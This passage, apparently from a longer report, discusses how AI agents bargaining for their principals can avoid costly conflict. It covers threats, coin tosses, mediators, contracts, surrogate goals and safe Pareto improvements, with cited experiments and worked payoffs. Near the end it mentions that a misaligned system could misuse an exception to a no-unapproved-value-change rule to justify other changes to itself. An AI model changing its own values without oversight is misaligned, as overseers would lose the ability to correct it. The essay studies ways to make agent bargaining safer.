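Developers can also train agents to concede, which no model in Payne's crises did. They could include contests in which giving up part of the prize is the best move, and score the concession by what it saves the principal. The main evidence that this would work is weak and comes from Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5.

An agent that concedes too readily will attract threats. A threat here is an offer to do something harmful that the threatener would not otherwise want to do. Suppose Bob's competitor Alice tells his agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves a market, which would be worth $300 to her. If the agent gives in with probability q, she gains 300q − 100(1 − q) dollars on average, so the threat is profitable only if q is above one quarter. Bob's agent can therefore make such threats unprofitable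 without refusing all of them. If Alice sometimes bluffs and saves the $100, though, the agent has to refuse more often.

Language models have not always recognized which threats matter. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early trials some models seemed never to give in to threats. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to harmful ones. The experiments used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so current models may do better.

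Ordinary bargaining can also look like a threat. A supplier that says it will sell to someone else if talks fail is describing what it would do anyway, and an agent that treated this as extortion would lose good deals. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann considers the distinction quite difficult to draw. Baumann also warns that a public commitment never to give in might lead threateners to punish the agent's principal to discourage such commitments.

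The agent itself should press its claims without making threats, which rarely worked in Payne's crises anyway.

### Deciding in advance who yields

A coin toss can settle a game of Chicken between equals. If the prize is worth 4 and losing a fight means losing 10, each side gets 1.2 on average in the Hawk–Dove equilibrium. With a fair toss they never fight, so each averages 2. Nobody has to enforce the result, because if the winner of the toss insists on the prize, the other side gets 0 by yielding and averages −3 by fighting.

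The rule could also favor whichever agent asked first, but the agents might then compete to send requests earlier. A coin toss avoids this but doesn't account for need. If the slot is worth 40 to the laboratory and 10 to the retailer, a toss produces an average value of 25, while always giving the slot to the laboratory produces 40.

Getting both sides to agree to the toss is harder. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that if each player expects the other to swerve, neither will think a fair lottery is an improvement. A player might also claim to expect this in order to get better odds.

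A stronger agent may do better by fighting even after it loses the toss. If it wins 80 percent of fights, it would average 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 by fighting, which is better than yielding. The platform would therefore have to enforce the result of the toss, for example by rejecting requests from the agent that lost it.

### Mediators, contracts and promises

A mediator could also help the two agents avoid a fight. Suppose it announces that it will decide for any agent that joins. If both join, it will yield for both and they will split the prize, for 2 each. If only one joins, it will insist on that agent's behalf. An agent whose opponent has joined then gets at most 0 by staying out, so it should join too. But if one agent has already committed to insisting, an opponent that joins ends up in a fight and averages −3. The agents therefore have to join before either commits to insisting.

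Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested mediators and other mechanisms with six models in four games in which each player has a reason not to cooperate. In the mediator and contract versions, the agents proposed arrangements and voted on them. A contract specified payments between players that depended on what they did. In the table, 0 is the payoff when nobody cooperates and 100 the payoff when everyone does:

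| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After better-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7 | 2 |
| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 59 | 99 |
| **Mediator** | 70 | 100 |
| **Contract** | 80 | 100 |

Selecting agents for high payoffs made the outcome worse when there was no mechanism and much better when there was one, so whether selection favors harmful agents depends heavily on the rules they compete under. Not every mechanism worked well. When agents changed partners every round and saw records of their new partners' past behavior, the result was only 23 to 32.

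None of the four games was Chicken. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a mediator or contract can support any outcome that all players prefer to some equilibrium of the original game. An even split in Chicken qualifies, because both sides prefer it to the equilibrium in which they sometimes fight. But a side that expects the equilibrium in which it takes everything has no reason to accept a mediator or contract that splits the prize.

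A contract can change this by compensating the side that yields. If the laboratory pays the retailer 15 to withdraw, the laboratory keeps 25 of its 40. A coin toss would give the laboratory an average of 20 and the retailer 5. However, such payments could attract agents that claim a slot only to be paid to leave.

Weaker models may also fail to use a good arrangement. GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often didn't hand their decisions to a mediator, even though doing so would usually have left them better off.

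Agents can make some promises that others can check without reading their code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that a player can't break without the other side noticing, including "disarmament", a promise not to use certain moves. The two agents could promise to send no more than a hundred requests a minute, and the scheduler's log would show any breach. Since the log shows a breach only afterward, the penalty has to be larger than the gain from cheating.

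### Redirecting threats at something harmless

Baumann suggests a way to make a threat harmless if someone carries it out. The principal gives the agent a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that the principal doesn't otherwise care about. Baumann's example is preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. Someone who wants to extort the agent can then threaten to make the sphere, and if the agent refuses and they make it, the principal isn't harmed.

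Oesterheld and colleagues use a more practical example. Bob's agent cares as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing her from spending $100 on advertisements against him. To see what this changes, suppose the market is worth $300 to each of them, the advertisements would cost Bob $500, and the agent gives in 40 percent of the time:

| | Alice threatens advertisements | Alice threatens to burn money |
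|---|---|---|
| **Bob's loss if his agent gives in** | $300 | $300 |
| **Bob's loss if his agent refuses** | $500 | $0 |
| **Bob's average loss** | $420 | $120 |
| **Alice's average gain** | $60 | $60 |

Alice has no reason to object, because she is just as likely to get the market and pays the same when she doesn't. Bob still loses the market as often as before, so a surrogate goal reduces the damage from threats but doesn't stop extortion.

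The agent has to respond to both threats in the same way. Alice would go back to threatening advertisements if the agent gave in less often to threats to burn money, and it would attract more threats if it gave in more often. Alice must also believe that the agent has the new goal. Even then, she might make both threats at once, or choose the advertisements because both threats work equally well for her. The Center on Long-Term Risk, an organization that studies conflict between AI systems, therefore describes surrogate goals as ones the agent cares about slightly more than the original.

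Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies private information as a further difficulty. Both sides may be unsure exactly how attractive each threat is to the threatener, so the principal may choose a surrogate that is too hard or too easy to threaten.

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models the money-burning goal in 101 scenarios. Simply explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked much better, and so did a three-step procedure. The model first decides whether a message threatens the surrogate goal. If so, it rewrites the message as the equivalent ordinary threat, then answers that version in a fresh conversation. The fresh conversation prevents the model from reasoning that nobody would really be hurt.

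The three-step procedure also had the smallest side effects. In a separate set of 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons, it changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. These tests measured only how the threatened agent responded, not whether a threatening agent would believe in the surrogate goal and change its threat.

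### Keeping the contest but removing the damage

A surrogate goal is one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change that leaves every party at least as well off however the contest would have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) describes two countries whose representatives must decide whether to claim an oil-rich desert. If both send armies, they fight a devastating war. The countries could instead tell their representatives to send only a political leader, and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face the same strategic problem as before, but nobody dies if the leaders clash.

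The same idea works for a slot worth 4 with a fighting cost of 10. The principals tell their agents that if both insist, the scheduler will split the night, but the agents must count this as a loss of 3, the average result of a real fight. The agents should then insist 40 percent of the time, as they did before, and both will insist in 16 percent of contests. In those contests each principal gets 2 instead of −3, so its average over all contests rises from 1.2 to 2. This equals the average from a coin toss, but here the principals don't have to agree on anyone's chances of winning.

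Each principal would gain by secretly telling its agent that the clash is harmless, because the agent could then insist every time. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore make each side's instruction conditional on the other's, so each side must be able to verify the other agent's real goals.

If none of the harmless substitutes for a fight has the right payoffs, the players can sometimes create one that does by using payments. In an example from Sauerberg and Oesterheld, the winner gets 5, the side that yields gets 1, each side gets 3 if both yield, and each loses 9 in a crash. One player could also concede completely, which would give the other 8 and itself nothing. No sensible player would normally do this, but it produces the largest total. By agreeing to use this option and share the proceeds, the players can change the payoffs to 5 for winning, 3 for yielding, 4 each if both yield, and −2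 each for a crash. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to hold firm or yield as before.

If no such option exists, the players could sell an outsider the right to a payment they owe if both dare. In the same game without the complete concession, the players agree to avoid the real crash, so they always have a total of 6 to share. If both dare, each must still end up with −9, and the outsider receives the difference of 24. If each dares one time in six, both dare one time in 36, so the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. The players split the proceeds, and their incentives stay the same. The outsider must have no way to influence them, since it profits when both dare.

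### Testing against the opponents an agent will meet

An agent that does well against copies of itself may do badly against others. With contracts available, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 56 on Tewolde and colleagues' scale in the mixed population, partly because it was sometimes too generous to models that didn't cooperate. As those models became rarer, its score rose to 80. In one of the games, the small Qwen model fell from second place to second from last after the population changed.

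The effect of a stronger opponent can also be modest. When Liang and Xu replaced a GPT-5.2 buyer with the smaller GPT-5-mini against the same GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9 to 35.2 percent. A developer can't tell beforehand which pairings will go badly, so it has to test them. With six models, testing each one in both roles against every model, including itself, takes 36 pairings.

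Developers should test an agent against both much stronger and much weaker opponents, because they pose different risks. A much stronger opponent might discover the agent's risk limit through repeated play and hold out just beyond it. A much weaker one might miss an obvious sign that it should yield, which is dangerous if the agent is relying on it to do so. Developers should record disasters and the principal's total payoff in each pairing. They should also include an opponent that knows the agent's habits and tries to exploit them, and repeat the tests when rivals update their models.

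### What one developer can do alone

The remedies need cooperation from different people:

| Remedy | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| **Risk limits, better scoring, training to concede** | One developer or principal |
| **Testing in real pairings** | One developer with access to rivals' models |
| **Surrogate goals** | One developer, but opponents must be able to check the goal |
| **Coin tosses, mediators, contracts** | Both sides, usually through a platform |
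| **Replacing a fight with a harmless clash** | Both sides, with instructions each can verify |
| **Liability and compulsory insurance** | Courts, lawmakers or a platform |

If only one developer adopts the first remedies, its agents will lose some contests to reckless ones. Its customers are still better off than if their agents had fought. But customers who look only at wins may leave, so a platform could help by publishing the losses each agent's contests caused its principal. States that try to agree on shared limits have no platform above them to publish such losses.

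Developers can also avoid ruling out remedies they may need later. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a rule that an AI system may never change its values without human approval. If the system couldn't reach any humans, that rule would stop it from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for such cases, but a misaligned system could misuse that exception to justify other changes.

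### Would the stronger side agree?

A strong agent has little reason to accept a rule that gives its opponent an equal chance. If the prize is worth 4 and the loser of a fight suffers a loss of 10, an agent that wins 80 percent of fights can usually expect the weaker one to yield. It then gets the full 4, compared with an average of 2 from a coin toss. It would prefer the toss only if it thought the weaker agent was more than 71 percent likely to fight.

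The stronger side might be more willing to accept a rule that preserves its advantage. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses simulated conflict, in which two sides that fail to agree accept the result of a simulated war. In the contest for the slot, a simulated fight would be worth 3.2 to the stronger side and 0.8 to the weaker one, compared with 1.2 and −7.2 for a real fight.

Without the agreement, the weaker agent would have yielded to avoid a real fight. With it, the weaker agent has nothing to lose by contesting the slot, and if it does, the stronger agent's payoff falls from 4 to 3.2. So the stronger agent should agree only if the weaker one will demand no more than it would have without the agreement.

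*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that renegotiate, meaning they replace a failed negotiation with an outcome better for both sides. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the paper gives conditions under which each side would choose to renegotiate, but they require each side to verify how the other's program would have acted in other circumstances. Language models don't yet allow that kind of verification. The sides might also prefer different improvements and have to bargain over which one to use.

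Strong agents have more reason to accept equal rules when a fight would be disastrous. If the loser of a fight lost 1,000 instead of 10, an agent that wins 80 percent of the time would expect to lose about 197 by fighting. Even a 1 percent chance that the weaker agent would fight would then make a coin toss the better choice for the stronger agent. A weaker agent that wants such a rule therefore has to convince the stronger one that it might not yield.
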